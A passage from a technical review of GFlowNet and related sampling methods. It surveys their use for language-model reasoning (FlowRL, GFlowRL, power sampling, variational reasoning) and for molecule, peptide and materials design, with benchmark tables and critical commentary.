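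Exploration was the harder problem. When the policy could generate text freely, it drifted towards meaningless text, which it produced with high probability despite the low reward. Sun and colleagues therefore compared each text with a reference written by a stronger model and discarded those that scored too far below it. They report that the 7-billion-parameter model improved by 6.6% over its base model and beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, by 10.6%. The filter helps accuracy, but training doesn't correct the policy on the discarded texts, so its probabilities for them may be wrong. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) uses the same kind of filter and finally keeps only the highest-scoring answer instead of averaging.

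*Latent Thought Flow* (2026) samples reasoning as a variable-length sequence of continuous vectors instead of readable text. This makes exploration even harder, because most points in the vector space are meaningless and no training data show what a good intermediate vector looks like.

Another approach uses a type of language model that can condition on the ending directly. A *masked diffusion language model* learns to fill in hidden tokens at any position, so a program can write the answer at the end and let the model fill in the reasoning before it. Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did this without a GFlowNet in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, using LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this type. Its base version solved 51.2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training on reasoning it had filled in from the correct answers, it solved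 66.1%, slightly more than the 64.6% it reached after training on reasoning written by people. This is good evidence that sampling from p(Z|X,Y) is useful.

### A perfect sampler of the model's own beliefs

It is unclear whether the same training could produce a sampler of scientific theories. The reward in these experiments was mostly the frozen model's probability, with p(Z|X) as the prior and p(Y|X,Z) as the likelihood. A perfectly trained sampler would therefore draw from the posterior that these probabilities define, and would reproduce any errors in them.

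In the two-protein example, suppose a language model was trained on many papers claiming that A drives B, and therefore generates "A drives B" 18 times as often as "B drives A". The four cells fit both theories equally well, so the posterior odds remain 18 to 1. If we leave out the "no link" theory, the predicted chance that B is active after the drug is (18 × 0.9 + 0.5)/19, or 0.88, instead of 0.70 with equal priors. More training brings the sampler's prediction closer to 0.88.

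Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge. Their arithmetic results show how serious this limitation can be. They put three worked examples in the reward model's prompt to improve its scores, but for the question 1 − 9 + 8, the correct steps still had a log-reward of only −27.75, compared with −13.17 for the useless text "1 - 9 - 8". A perfect sampler would write the useless text about two million times as often as those correct steps. In the other two examples they print, useless text had a higher reward by factors of about 11,000 and 900.

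Hu and colleagues attribute the GFlowNet's success here to matching the whole distribution instead of a single mode. This cannot fully explain the results on these three questions, because the policy wrote the correct steps, which samples from the target distribution would hardly ever contain. The policy did well partly because it had not matched its target, and the 50 demonstrations probably kept it near sensible calculations.

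*Power sampling* provides a more direct test. Its target is p(Z|X) raised to a power α, as in the sentence-continuation experiment, and it uses no known answer or outside reward. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used MCMC to sample from this target and reported reasoning on a par with that of a model trained by reinforcement learning. If this result holds, the language model's own probabilities would already define a good target, and better sampling would be enough without further training.

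In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that existing samplers don't reach the target with realistic amounts of compute. In one run of sequential Monte Carlo with 64 particles, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final texts had only six distinct beginnings. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the target more closely by minimizing the reverse KL divergence. The table gives accuracy in percent for α = 4 on competition mathematics (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). "Best of several" means generating several texts and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

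| Model and test | Sharpening each token | Sequential Monte Carlo | Best of several | Fine-tuned to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base, mathematics | 63.1 | 70.6 | 67.2 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct, mathematics | 75.4 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct, science | 35.1 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 29.4 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 29.2 |

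Matching the target more closely helped one model and did little for another. The Qwen base model collapsed to very short answers, because short texts have higher total probabilities and raising these to the power of 4 exaggerates the difference. The cruder samplers, like the arithmetic policy, avoided this failure only because they never got close to the target.

The fine-tuning loss doesn't show how far the models still were from the target, because the target's log Z is unknown. Power sampling has no observed answer Y to correct the model's preferences, and it exaggerates them. Averaging many samples would not necessarily help, because repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer (*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, 2026).

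### Replacing the frozen model's likelihood

GFlowNet training works with any positive reward, so a more reliable reward can replace the language model's judgement. *Accurate and Diverse LLM Mathematical Reasoning via Automated PRM-Guided GFlowNets* (2025), for example, guides the sampler with a separate network that scores reasoning steps.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, replace p(Y|X,Z) with a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. They use variational inference, not a GFlowNet. One network reasons from the question alone, while a second also receives the correct answer as a hint. Training alternates between two steps:

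1. The first network writes several reasoning texts and answers several times after each. The second network trains on these texts, weighted by the share of correct answers.
2. The second network writes new texts using the hint. The first network trains on these, again giving more weight to texts that lead to correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematics, programming and science questions with two model families. *RAVR* (2025) and *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) also let the model see the answer during training, because a model given only a hard question may rarely produce reasoning worth learning from.

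These results support the reply on accuracy, but the sampled texts do not follow an exact posterior. The correct weight in step 2 would also include the ratio of the text's probability under the first network to its probability under the second. This ratio is very noisy over thousands of tokens, so Zhou and colleagues use its average per token. If the ratio is 0.001 for a text of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.993, and the text keeps 99.3% of its weight instead of 0.1%.

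A correct answer also doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Horvitz and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned LLaDA the answers to 1,419 problems it had failed and let it fill in the steps. Two other models judged the reasoning correct in only 38% and 43% of cases. Rewarding correct final answers would therefore reward many faulty solutions, which matters if the reasoning is itself the hypothesis.

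For scientific theories, there is often a better replacement. If a theory is precise enough to simulate, a program can compute the likelihood of the measurements without the language model. Suppose the protein laboratory forces A on in ten new cells and B is active in only five. This result is about 165 times as likely under "B drives A" as under "A drives B", so the odds change from 18 to 1 in favor of A driving B to about 9 to 1 against it. With only the original four cells, however, a computed likelihood would leave the odds at 18 to 1, because the bias is in the prior. The prior that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI depends on the length of a theory's description, so it would give both directions the same probability.

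Replacing both parts of the reward creates a new problem. A language model divides the probability of a theory among all its wordings, so their probabilities add up to the right total for the theory. A reward computed from the theory's content instead gives every wording the full amount. A theory with ten acceptable wordings would then be sampled ten times as often as an equally good theory with one, which is another form of the path-counting error. Sampling theories in a formal notation that has only one expression for each theory would avoid this, as samplers of causal graphs over named variables already do.

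## Training large reasoning models to match a reward distribution

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and developers usually train them with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-J on reasoning of at most 20 tokens, but later teams have used trajectory balance for answers of up to 32,000 tokens.

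Their aim is to keep several correct ways of solving a problem instead of concentrating on one. Let r(y) be the score of an answer *y* to a question *x*, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The target distribution is

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where p_ref is the model before this training, β sets how much correctness counts, and Z(x) is the partition function for this question. The numerator is the GFlowNet's reward, although reinforcement learning papers call r itself the reward. In Bayesian terms, p_ref is the prior and the exponential acts as the likelihood.

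Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.3 and by geometry with probability 0.1, and otherwise gets it wrong. If β = 3, each correct answer counts e³ ≈ 20 times as much as a wrong one, and the target probabilities are 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07. The two methods keep their ratio of 3 to 1. A model that always solved the problem by algebra would have a higher average score, 1 instead of 0.93, so training that only maximizes the average score does nothing to preserve the geometry solution.

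### FlowRL

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train language models to match this target using trajectory balance. Text has only one construction order, so the plain loss is the squared logarithm of Z(x)q(y|x) / (p_ref(y|x)e^{βr(y)}), where *q* is the model in training. They needed three additions to make it work on long answers.

The first is a separate network for the partition function, because Z differs between questions. Z is 8.6 in the example, but would be 1.2 if the model were right only 1% of the time. FlowRL's network has three layers, takes the language model's internal representation of the question as input, and outputs log Z(x).

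The second is *length normalization*. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over as many as 8,000 tokens, and the gradient can grow with this sum until training becomes unstable. FlowRL therefore divides the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, |y|.

The third addition corrects for stale samples. The program generates a large batch of answers and then makes several updates, so most updates use answers from a slightly older model, q_old. FlowRL multiplies each answer's loss by an *importance weight*, *w* = q/q_old, clipped to stay near 1. The full loss is

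$$\mathcal L=w\left(\log Z(x)+\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\,\hat r(y)\right)^2$$

Without the weights, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. The weights would be unnecessary if the model were trained perfectly, but a run of a few hundred updates ends far from the optimum, so the result depends on which answers are used for training.

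This loss standardizes the score r̂ by subtracting the average score of the answers to the same question and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. The gap between the standardized scores of correct and wrong answers is about 3 when one answer in eight is correct and 2 when four in eight are. The target therefore shifts as the model improves.

Length normalization has a larger effect. If we set the loss to zero and solve for *q*, we get

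$$q(y\mid x)=p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{|y|\,(\beta\hat r(y)-\log Z(x))}$$

If this triples the probability of a correct 1,000-token answer, it multiplies the probability of an equally correct 2,000-token answer by nine. The effective β also becomes β|y|, which runs into the thousands, so the target gives almost no probability to wrong answers.

### GFlowRL

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, argue that the partition network is unnecessary and harmful. It starts from random weights and has only a few hundred updates in which to learn Z for every question, whereas the language model starts out well trained. When they replaced its output with random numbers, accuracy at 7 billion parameters went from 35.6% to 36.2%. They also examined the gradients of a FlowRL run and found that 55 of 421 updates had a norm above a million, while GRPO's average was 0.24. (GRPO raises the probability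 of answers that score above the average for their question.)

When a model trains on its own fresh samples, errors in log Z add noise but do not change the average update, or barely change it with length normalization. This makes the result with random numbers less surprising. At 32 billion parameters, however, random numbers reduced accuracy from 48.4% to 44.7%, so the learned network may have helped somewhat at that size.

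GFlowRL instead estimates log Z from the batch, using the answers the model has generated for each question. It keeps length normalization and importance weights, and it clips the *flow gap*, the value that the loss squares, computed before the current update. Clipping keeps a few extreme answers from dominating. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.0%. Liu and colleagues chose unequal limits so that the model could raise probabilities faster than it lowers them, but their printed formula puts the tighter limit on increases, so the sign is worth checking before implementing the method.

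They report that a VarGrad-type variance loss barely improved on the untrained model, which is puzzling. The gradient through the batch mean is zero, so with fresh samples and no clipping, the loss should give almost the same update as GFlowRL. GFlowRL worked fairly well without clipping, so some other setting probably caused the failure.

### Mathematics and programming results

The next table shows average accuracy in percent on the six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. The last two columns are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The first uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, and the second uses 22 billion of its 235 billion.

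| Method | 7B | 32B | 30B mixture | 235B mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | – | – |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 75.8 | 82.4 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | did not converge | did not converge |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 | 78.3 | 83.4 |

The 235-billion-parameter model is the largest that Liu and colleagues know to have trained stably with a GFlowNet-style loss. On this model, GFlowRL beat GRPO by only one point, but it made 30 updates to GRPO's 100. GRPO also did better on some benchmarks despite its lower average. For example, on AMC 2023, a competition benchmark, the 7B model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO.

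Some of GFlowRL's five-point gain over FlowRL in the 7B comparison could come from differences in settings rather than from the loss. Liu and colleagues evidently reused Zhu and colleagues' published results for PPO, GRPO and FlowRL, since the figures match to the second decimal. Zhu and colleagues generated eight answers per question during training, while the settings listed for GFlowRL specify 16. The two papers also list different sampling settings for the tests. GFlowRL is not an independent replication of FlowRL's lead over GRPO either, because the two papers share two authors.

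For programming, both papers started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to reason. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and Codeforces is a competition site that gives participants ratings similar to those used in chess.

| Method | LiveCodeBench, average of 16 tries (%) | LiveCodeBench, solved in at least one of 16 (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.7 | 49.5 | 887 |
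| GRPO | 32.8 | 52.3 | 1,314 |
| PPO | 35.1 | 54.5 | 1,403 |
| FlowRL | 37.4 | 56.3 | 1,549 |
| GFlowRL | 38.6 | 58.1 | 1,646 |

GFlowRL's lead over GRPO is 5.9 points on the average try and 5.7 points with 16 tries. This looks like a general gain in accuracy, with little sign of wider coverage, because methods that mainly preserved more solution paths should help most when a model gets many tries.

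The 14-billion-parameter GFlowRL model reached a Codeforces rating of 2,048 after 400 updates, close to the 2,073 of OpenAI's older o3-mini. FlowRL reached 1,904. DeepCoder, which started from the same model as GFlowRL and trained on the same data with a variant of GRPO, reached 1,936 after 600 updates. With 16 tries per problem, GFlowRL solved 257 of 408 Codeforces problems and DeepCoder solved 151. This looks like wider coverage, but part of the gap may come from unfinished answers, since DeepCoder never finished a program in the first two examples that Liu and colleagues print.

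### Asynchronous trajectory balance

Generating long answers takes much more time than computing an update from them, so in ordinary reinforcement learning the processors often wait for each other. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, separate the two jobs:

1. Several "searchers", each with its own copy of the model, write and score answers without pausing.
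2. The answers go into a shared replay buffer.
3. A "trainer" draws answers from the buffer and updates the model by trajectory balance, with log Z estimated from the batch.
4. Every few updates, the searchers receive the new model.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter model that solved 40.3% of the problems after supervised training. Asynchronous training raised this to 54.6%, averaged over three runs, in 82 minutes on four GPUs. They estimate that the only earlier method with comparable accuracy took nearly 50 times as long. An asynchronous version of online DPO, a rival method, took 1.5 times as long and its final accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower. The NeurIPS version, by Bartoldson and colleagues, extends the tests to models with 7 billion parameters.

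Old answers were of limited use, although the loss works with answers of any age. In the mathematics runs, the trainer drew from the most recent additions to the buffer 95% of the time, and updating the searchers more often helped. In a second task, summarizing Reddit posts, the trained model's summaries won 82% of comparisons judged by a larger model when 50% of the training answers were recent, but only 67% when 40% were.

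Asynchronous training doesn't require trajectory balance either. PRIME-RL, a training library from Prime Intellect, uses a different loss and by default lets the model that generates answers lag two updates behind the model being trained.

### The same optimum as penalized reinforcement learning

The main objection to this line of work is that ordinary reinforcement learning can already have the same goal. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximizes the average score minus *b* times KL(q‖p_ref). If we divide this by *b* and write β for 1/*b*, we get

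$$\begin{aligned}\beta\,\mathbb E_{q}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})&=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{q(y)}\\&=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)\end{aligned}$$

Z doesn't depend on *q*, so the best model is p\*(y) = p_ref(y)e^{r(y)/b}/Z, the target that FlowRL starts from. In the algebra and geometry example, the target distribution scores log 8.6 = 2.16 and a model that always uses algebra scores 3 − log(1/0.3) = 1.80, so the penalty alone is enough to make keeping both methods the better choice.

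Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (*Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, 2025) prove that relative trajectory balance, the loss for adapting pretrained diffusion models, equals, up to a constant factor, the loss of Trust-PCL, a penalized reinforcement learning method from 2018. FlowRL's loss has the same form without its length normalization, standardized scores and importance weights.

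Deleu and colleagues also repeated a test that had seemed to favour the GFlowNet approach, in which a model had to reweight a mixture of 25 Gaussian clusters. The original paper reported that penalized reinforcement learning missed some of the clusters. Deleu and colleagues traced this to a reward that defined a different target. With the reward corrected and training on samples from other sources, REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, recovered the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance. Bengio is an author of both papers, so this criticism comes from within the field.

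The summarization results support the same conclusion. Bartoldson and colleagues compared their method with three others that can optimize the penalized objective, and its advantage was speed. Its win rate was 86%, compared with 86% for PPO, 85% for online DPO and 82% for a variant of REINFORCE, and all four models stayed about equally close to the original.

The larger gains over GRPO don't answer the objection. Liu and colleagues list a penalty weight of zero in their GRPO training settings, so nothing in its objective encouraged the model to keep its original variety. Their comparison therefore changes both the goal and the optimization method. Separating the two would require running GRPO with a matching penalty and the same number of answers per question. FlowRL and GFlowRL may still be better ways to reach the shared optimum, and Deleu and colleagues expect advanced losses of this kind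 to have clearer benefits on harder tasks. But the evidence so far is for better optimization of a goal that is not new.

### Varied answers and the target distribution

In both papers, a language model rated the variety of 16 answers to the same problem on a scale from 1 to 5. In Liu and colleagues' test, PPO averaged 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. The differences between the older methods (PPO and GRPO) and the newer ones are well beyond the noise in the ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 0.7.

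However, a sampler can get a higher rating while matching the target less closely. In the example with algebra and geometry, a perfect sampler would use algebra in about 11 of 16 answers. The judge's instructions assign a rating of 2 when 11 to 13 answers share an approach and 3 when 7 to 10 do, so a sampler that split its answers evenly between the two methods would get a better rating than the perfect one. The judge is also not instructed to check whether the answers are correct. Zhu and colleagues used problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and FlowRL solved less than a quarter of them at either model size, so most of its varied answers were wrong.

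Only one test in these two papers had a known target, a mixture of three Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. After 500 updates, GRPO had collapsed onto one cluster, GFlowRL covered several, and FlowRL's samples were close to uniform. Liu and colleagues show this only in plots and don't report a measured distance between the samples and the target. If FlowRL matches targets this badly after a few hundred updates, something other than an accurate match must explain its lead over GRPO in mathematics.

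A more direct check would take little extra computation, because training already calculates the necessary probabilities. A perfectly trained model should have raised the probabilities of any two correct answers of the same length to the same question by the same factor, q/p_ref. The spread of that factor over many such answers would show how far the model is from its target, at least among the answers it still produces.

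## What the samplers have delivered in molecules and materials

In the mathematics benchmarks, one correct answer was enough, so the value of variety was hard to judge. Chemists looking for a drug or a battery material have a practical reason to want variety, because they test candidates in batches and select each batch using a computed score that only roughly predicts what will work.

### Why similar candidates fail together

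*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) describes how antibiotics are usually developed. Computer models screen about a million candidates. About a thousand of these go on to tests on bacteria, about ten to tests in mice, and perhaps one to trials in people. Each stage measures something the earlier ones could not. A molecule may bind strongly to its target protein and still be toxic because it also binds to many other proteins. Molecules with similar structures tend to share such faults.

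Suppose a laboratory can make 20 molecules, and each has a 10% chance of passing the later tests. If the 20 are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If they are variants of one structure that pass or fail together, the chance is 10%. With four unrelated families of five, it is 34%. The expected number of successes is two in every case, so a batch's average score does not reflect these differences.

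Laboratory measurements are imperfect guides too. Jain and colleagues note in their review that different experimental techniques can give binding strengths for the same molecule that differ by orders of magnitude. They also describe how work on silicon solar cells was yielding smaller and smaller improvements, and further progress required a very different material, which a search for the best silicon cell would never have found.

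### Proposing, testing and retraining

Testing is slow, so the sampler usually learns from a *proxy*, a fast model trained on past measurements. The two then take part in a loop:

1. Train the proxy on all the measurements so far.
2. Train the GFlowNet with the proxy's output as the reward.
3. Draw a batch of candidates and test them.
4. Add the results to the data and start again.

The proxy is least reliable far from its training data. Jain and colleagues therefore train several proxies and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. One of their reward functions, the *upper confidence bound*, adds a multiple of this uncertainty σ(x) to the average prediction μ(x):

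$$R(x)=\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

With κ = 1, a candidate with a prediction of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.8, while one with a prediction of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.75. The first candidate gets the higher reward because testing it would improve the proxy more. The resulting distribution describes which experiments look useful, so it is not a posterior over hypotheses.

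### The first molecule experiment

The target in the 2021 experiment was *soluble epoxide hydrolase* (sEH), an enzyme involved in heart and respiratory disease. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues scored 300,000 molecules with a *docking* program, which simulates how a molecule fits into a protein and estimates how strongly it binds. They rescaled the scores so that most fell between 0 and 10, then trained a neural network, the proxy, to predict them. Its mean squared error on new molecules was 0.6, or a typical error of about 0.8 points if it was measured on the rescaled scores.

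The GFlowNet built each molecule from up to eight fragments, using a library of 72. It trained on a million molecules with the flow matching loss, taking a random step 5% of the time. The baselines were MARS, an MCMC method designed for molecules, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The next table shows the average proxy score of each method's best molecules and the average pairwise similarity among its top 1,000, where 1 means identical by the measure used.

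| Method | Best 10 | Best 1,000 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 8.45 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| MARS | 8.31 | 7.64 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 8.25 | 7.82 | 0.62 |

The lead for the best ten molecules is small, well within the proxy's likely error, but it is larger for the best thousand. A fourth method, which combined a generative model with Bayesian optimization, got through only about a thousand molecules in the same time, and its best ten averaged 6.03.

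In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules with a score above 8. The proxy's training data contained 233 such molecules, and the GFlowNet found 39 of these. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues also counted *scaffolds*, the ring systems and links that remain after removing a molecule's side chains. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 scaffolds with a score above 8, and MARS found fewer than 100. Such counts depend on how a mode is defined. When a molecule counted as new only if it was sufficiently dissimilar to all earlier finds, the GFlowNet found just over 500 modes with a score above 7, and MARS still found fewer than 100.

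The comparison with PPO is weaker than it looks because this version of PPO was not rewarded for variety (see the section on losses). The result for MARS is more informative, because MARS is an MCMC method and would eventually cover the same modes.

A second test ran the full loop, with the docking program in place of the laboratory. The proxy started with 2,000 docked molecules, and each round added 200 more. After 1,800 new evaluations, the best ten molecules had an average docking reward of 8.83 with the GFlowNet and 8.27 with MARS. These scores come from the docking program itself, so errors in the proxy cannot inflate them.

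### Peptides, DNA and fluorescent proteins

Jain and colleagues tested the loop on three kinds of biological sequence, starting with antimicrobial peptides of up to 50 amino acids. They ran ten rounds of 1,000 candidates each, using a trained classifier in place of laboratory tests. In the table, diversity is the average distance between pairs of the best 100 peptides, and novelty is their average distance to the nearest peptide in the starting data.

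| Method | Score | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet with stored data and uncertainty | 0.932 | 22.3 | 28.4 |
| The same without uncertainty | 0.909 | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 0.868 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| DynaPPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.938 | 12.1 | 9.3 |
| COMs (improves known sequences) | 0.761 | 19.4 | 26.5 |

The full method found peptides about as good as DynaPPO's and much more varied. The plain GFlowNet's peptides were slightly less varied than DynaPPO's. Most of the full method's variety came from two additions, which were training partly on sequences already measured and rewarding uncertainty. Training on measured sequences worked best when they made up half of each batch. With a larger share, the network explored too little and its results were much worse.

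The second task was to find eight-letter DNA sequences that bind strongly to a human protein. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 such sequences, and the reward is binding activity that biologists had already measured in the laboratory, as Tiapkin and colleagues explain. Each method saw the lower-scoring half of the sequences and proposed 128 others in a single round. The GFlowNet's candidates scored 0.84, ahead of COMs at 0.74 and DynaPPO at 0.58. They were less varied than those of most competitors, so the GFlowNet's advantage was in quality. This is the best evidence in the study that a GFlowNet can find sequences that really work, although the space is small enough that a laboratory had already tested every sequence.

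The method failed on the third task, which was to design fluorescent proteins of 237 amino acids, starting from 5,000 examples that were all mutations of one natural protein.

| Method | Score | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet with stored data and uncertainty | 0.05 | 21.6 | 31.5 |
| DynaPPO | 0.05 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| COMs | 0.83 | 8.6 | 10.3 |

The GFlowNet had the highest diversity and novelty of the eight methods tested, and almost the lowest score. Jain and colleagues explain that a proxy trained on such a narrow set can have modes that don't exist in reality. A sampler that explores widely will find these false modes, while a method that stays close to known proteins avoids them. These figures are corrected ones that replaced the published results after people found problems with them. The GFlowNet's low score is also a reason to be careful with the high scores that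 subtrajectory balance reached on fluorescent proteins in the comparison of losses, since a predictor supplied those rewards too.

### Molecules that chemists can make

A molecule assembled from fragments obeys the rules of chemical bonding, but there may be no practical way to make it. SynFlowNet and a similar sampler, RGFN, therefore use chemical reactions as construction steps, so each finished molecule comes with a synthesis route from available starting materials.

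*Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026) proposes an alternative, S3-GFN, which generates molecules as text. It starts from a model trained on known chemistry and is trained further to favour molecules that can be made. The comparison again used a proxy for sEH binding, but on a different scale from the one used in 2021.

| Method | Share that can be made | Average proxy score | Diversity |
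|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet with fragments | 0% | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| SynFlowNet | 100% | 0.907 | 0.801 |
| S3-GFN before training | 30% | 0.482 | 0.877 |
| S3-GFN | 95% | 1.009 | 0.764 |

None of the fragment sampler's molecules passed the test for synthesizability, in which a computer program judges whether a molecule can be made. Most of the high-scoring molecules in the older experiments may therefore be impossible to make in practice. Restricting the sampler to known reactions removed this problem without lowering the score, and reduced diversity only slightly. The text-based method scored higher still, but produced the least varied molecules of the four methods.

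These samplers still require many evaluations. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) proposes a rival method and compares it with the reaction-based GFlowNets RGFN, SynFlowNet and RxnFlow. It found that GFlowNets produce diverse molecules but can use evaluations less efficiently. It notes that the GFlowNet studies scored between 100,000 and 300,000 molecules, which would not be possible within a day if each score came from a slow simulation. At one minute per molecule, a single processor would take about seven months to score 300,000.

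Crystal-GFN builds a crystal by choosing a symmetry group, a chemical composition and the dimensions of the repeating cell, and it can exclude combinations that break physical rules. Its reward comes from a network that predicts the energy released when the crystal forms, a rough guide to stability. Crystal-GFN doesn't choose the positions of the atoms, so someone would have to work these out before simulating or making the material.

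### When every evaluation counts

The first molecule experiment allowed a million calls to a fast proxy. *Sample Efficiency Matters* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested methods when evaluations are scarce, limiting each to 10,000 molecules per task. Its benchmark, *practical molecular optimization* (PMO), has 23 tasks, such as rediscovering a known drug or finding molecules that a model predicts will block a disease-related protein.

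The main score is the average reward of the ten best molecules so far, averaged over the whole run. This favours methods that improve early. If one method rises steadily to 0.8 within the first 1,000 evaluations and stays there, it scores 0.76. If another needs all 10,000 to get to the same level, it scores 0.40. Here are some of the ranks among the 25 methods:

| Rank | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | REINVENT (reinforcement learning on molecules written as text) |
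| 2 | Graph GA (a genetic algorithm) |
| 11 | MARS |
| 16 | GFlowNet |
| 19 | Random choice from a database |
| 22 | GFlowNet with the propose-and-retrain loop |

The ordinary GFlowNet did only slightly better than picking molecules from a database at random, and the version with a retrained proxy did worse. MARS, which the GFlowNet had beaten in 2021, finished five places ahead of it. One likely reason is that a GFlowNet has to learn a policy for the whole space before it samples well, and it had only 10,000 evaluations, a hundredth of the number in the earlier experiment. Gao and colleagues suggest that the retrained proxy hurt performance because it was often inaccurate and the strategy built on it was too simple.

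The benchmark is somewhat unfair to GFlowNets. It does not reward variety, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and REINVENT started with a network already trained on 250,000 drug-like molecules. But a chemist would have access to the same database, and the limit of 10,000 evaluations is generous. A laboratory testing 200 compounds per round would need 50 rounds to reach it. Gao and colleagues consider hundreds of evaluations more realistic, and no method solved more than the easiest tasks with so few.

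### Genetic search and pretraining

In *Genetic-guided GFlowNets for Sample Efficient Molecular Optimization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced Genetic GFN, a GFlowNet method that ranked first on this benchmark. It starts with a network trained to write valid molecules as text. In each round, the network writes new molecules, and a genetic algorithm combines pieces of good ones and makes random changes. The network then trains on the results by trajectory balance, sampling good molecules more often. A penalty keeps it close to the original network so that it still writes valid molecules.

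The highest possible total over the 23 tasks is 23.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| GFlowNet with fragments | 9.9 |
| REINVENT | 15.2 |
| Text-based GFlowNet with local search | 15.2 |
| Mol GA (an improved genetic algorithm) | 15.7 |
| Genetic GFN without the genetic search | 15.7 |
| Genetic GFN | 16.2 |

The genetic search added only about 0.5 points to the score, and most of the improvement over the fragment-based GFlowNet, about 5.8 points, was achieved without it. This suggests that the larger obstacle in 2022 was starting from an untrained network and a limited set of fragments. Half-point differences should also be treated with caution, because REINVENT scored a full point lower in the original benchmark than here.

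Comparison with an older method, GEGL, which scored 14.4, gives some support to the GFlowNet loss. GEGL also trains a text-writing network on molecules from a genetic algorithm, but it imitates the best ones equally instead of matching their rewards. The two programs differ in other ways too, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

Kim and colleagues also designed molecules to block two proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19. The score combined a docking simulation with estimates of how drug-like a molecule is and how easy it is to make. On the first protein, Genetic GFN scored 0.89 after 100 training steps. After 1,000 steps, an ordinary GFlowNet scored 0.33, REINVENT 0.72 and the best competitor 0.77. The competitors' figures came from an earlier paper, so their settings may not have matched Genetic GFN's exactly.

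GFlowNets have also done well with far fewer evaluations. On a task with two predicted drug properties and 1,000 evaluations, Graph GA scored 0.37, an earlier GFlowNet variant 0.67, and Genetic GFN 0.72 on a measure that rewards good trade-offs between the properties. A sampler that covers many compromises has an advantage when there are several goals, because no single molecule is best for all of them.

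### Good candidates and correct proportions

None of these benchmarks required the samplers to match their target distributions, and there are signs that the samplers didn't. In the 2021 experiment, the reward was the proxy score raised to the power 10, so a molecule with a score of 8 should have appeared 3.8 times as often as one with a score of 7. With the slope of 0.58 discussed earlier, the ratio was only about 2.2. The network still found more good molecules than the competing methods did.

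Genetic GFN doesn't aim for exact proportions. Its penalty pulls the network away from the target distribution. Writing molecules as text also brings back the path-counting error, because one molecule can have several spellings and each may get the full reward. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC.

These errors hardly matter to a chemist choosing 200 compounds, as long as the batch contains good molecules of several kinds. The molecule results are good evidence that GFlowNets can find varied candidates in enormous spaces, but weak evidence that they can weigh hypotheses correctly.

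### From predicted scores to the laboratory

The results also differ in how close they come to a real discovery. The table puts the weakest kind of evidence first.

| Kind of evidence | Results |
|---|---|
| Score from a trained predictor or a formula | First sEH test, peptides, fluorescent proteins, PMO, reaction-based samplers, crystals |
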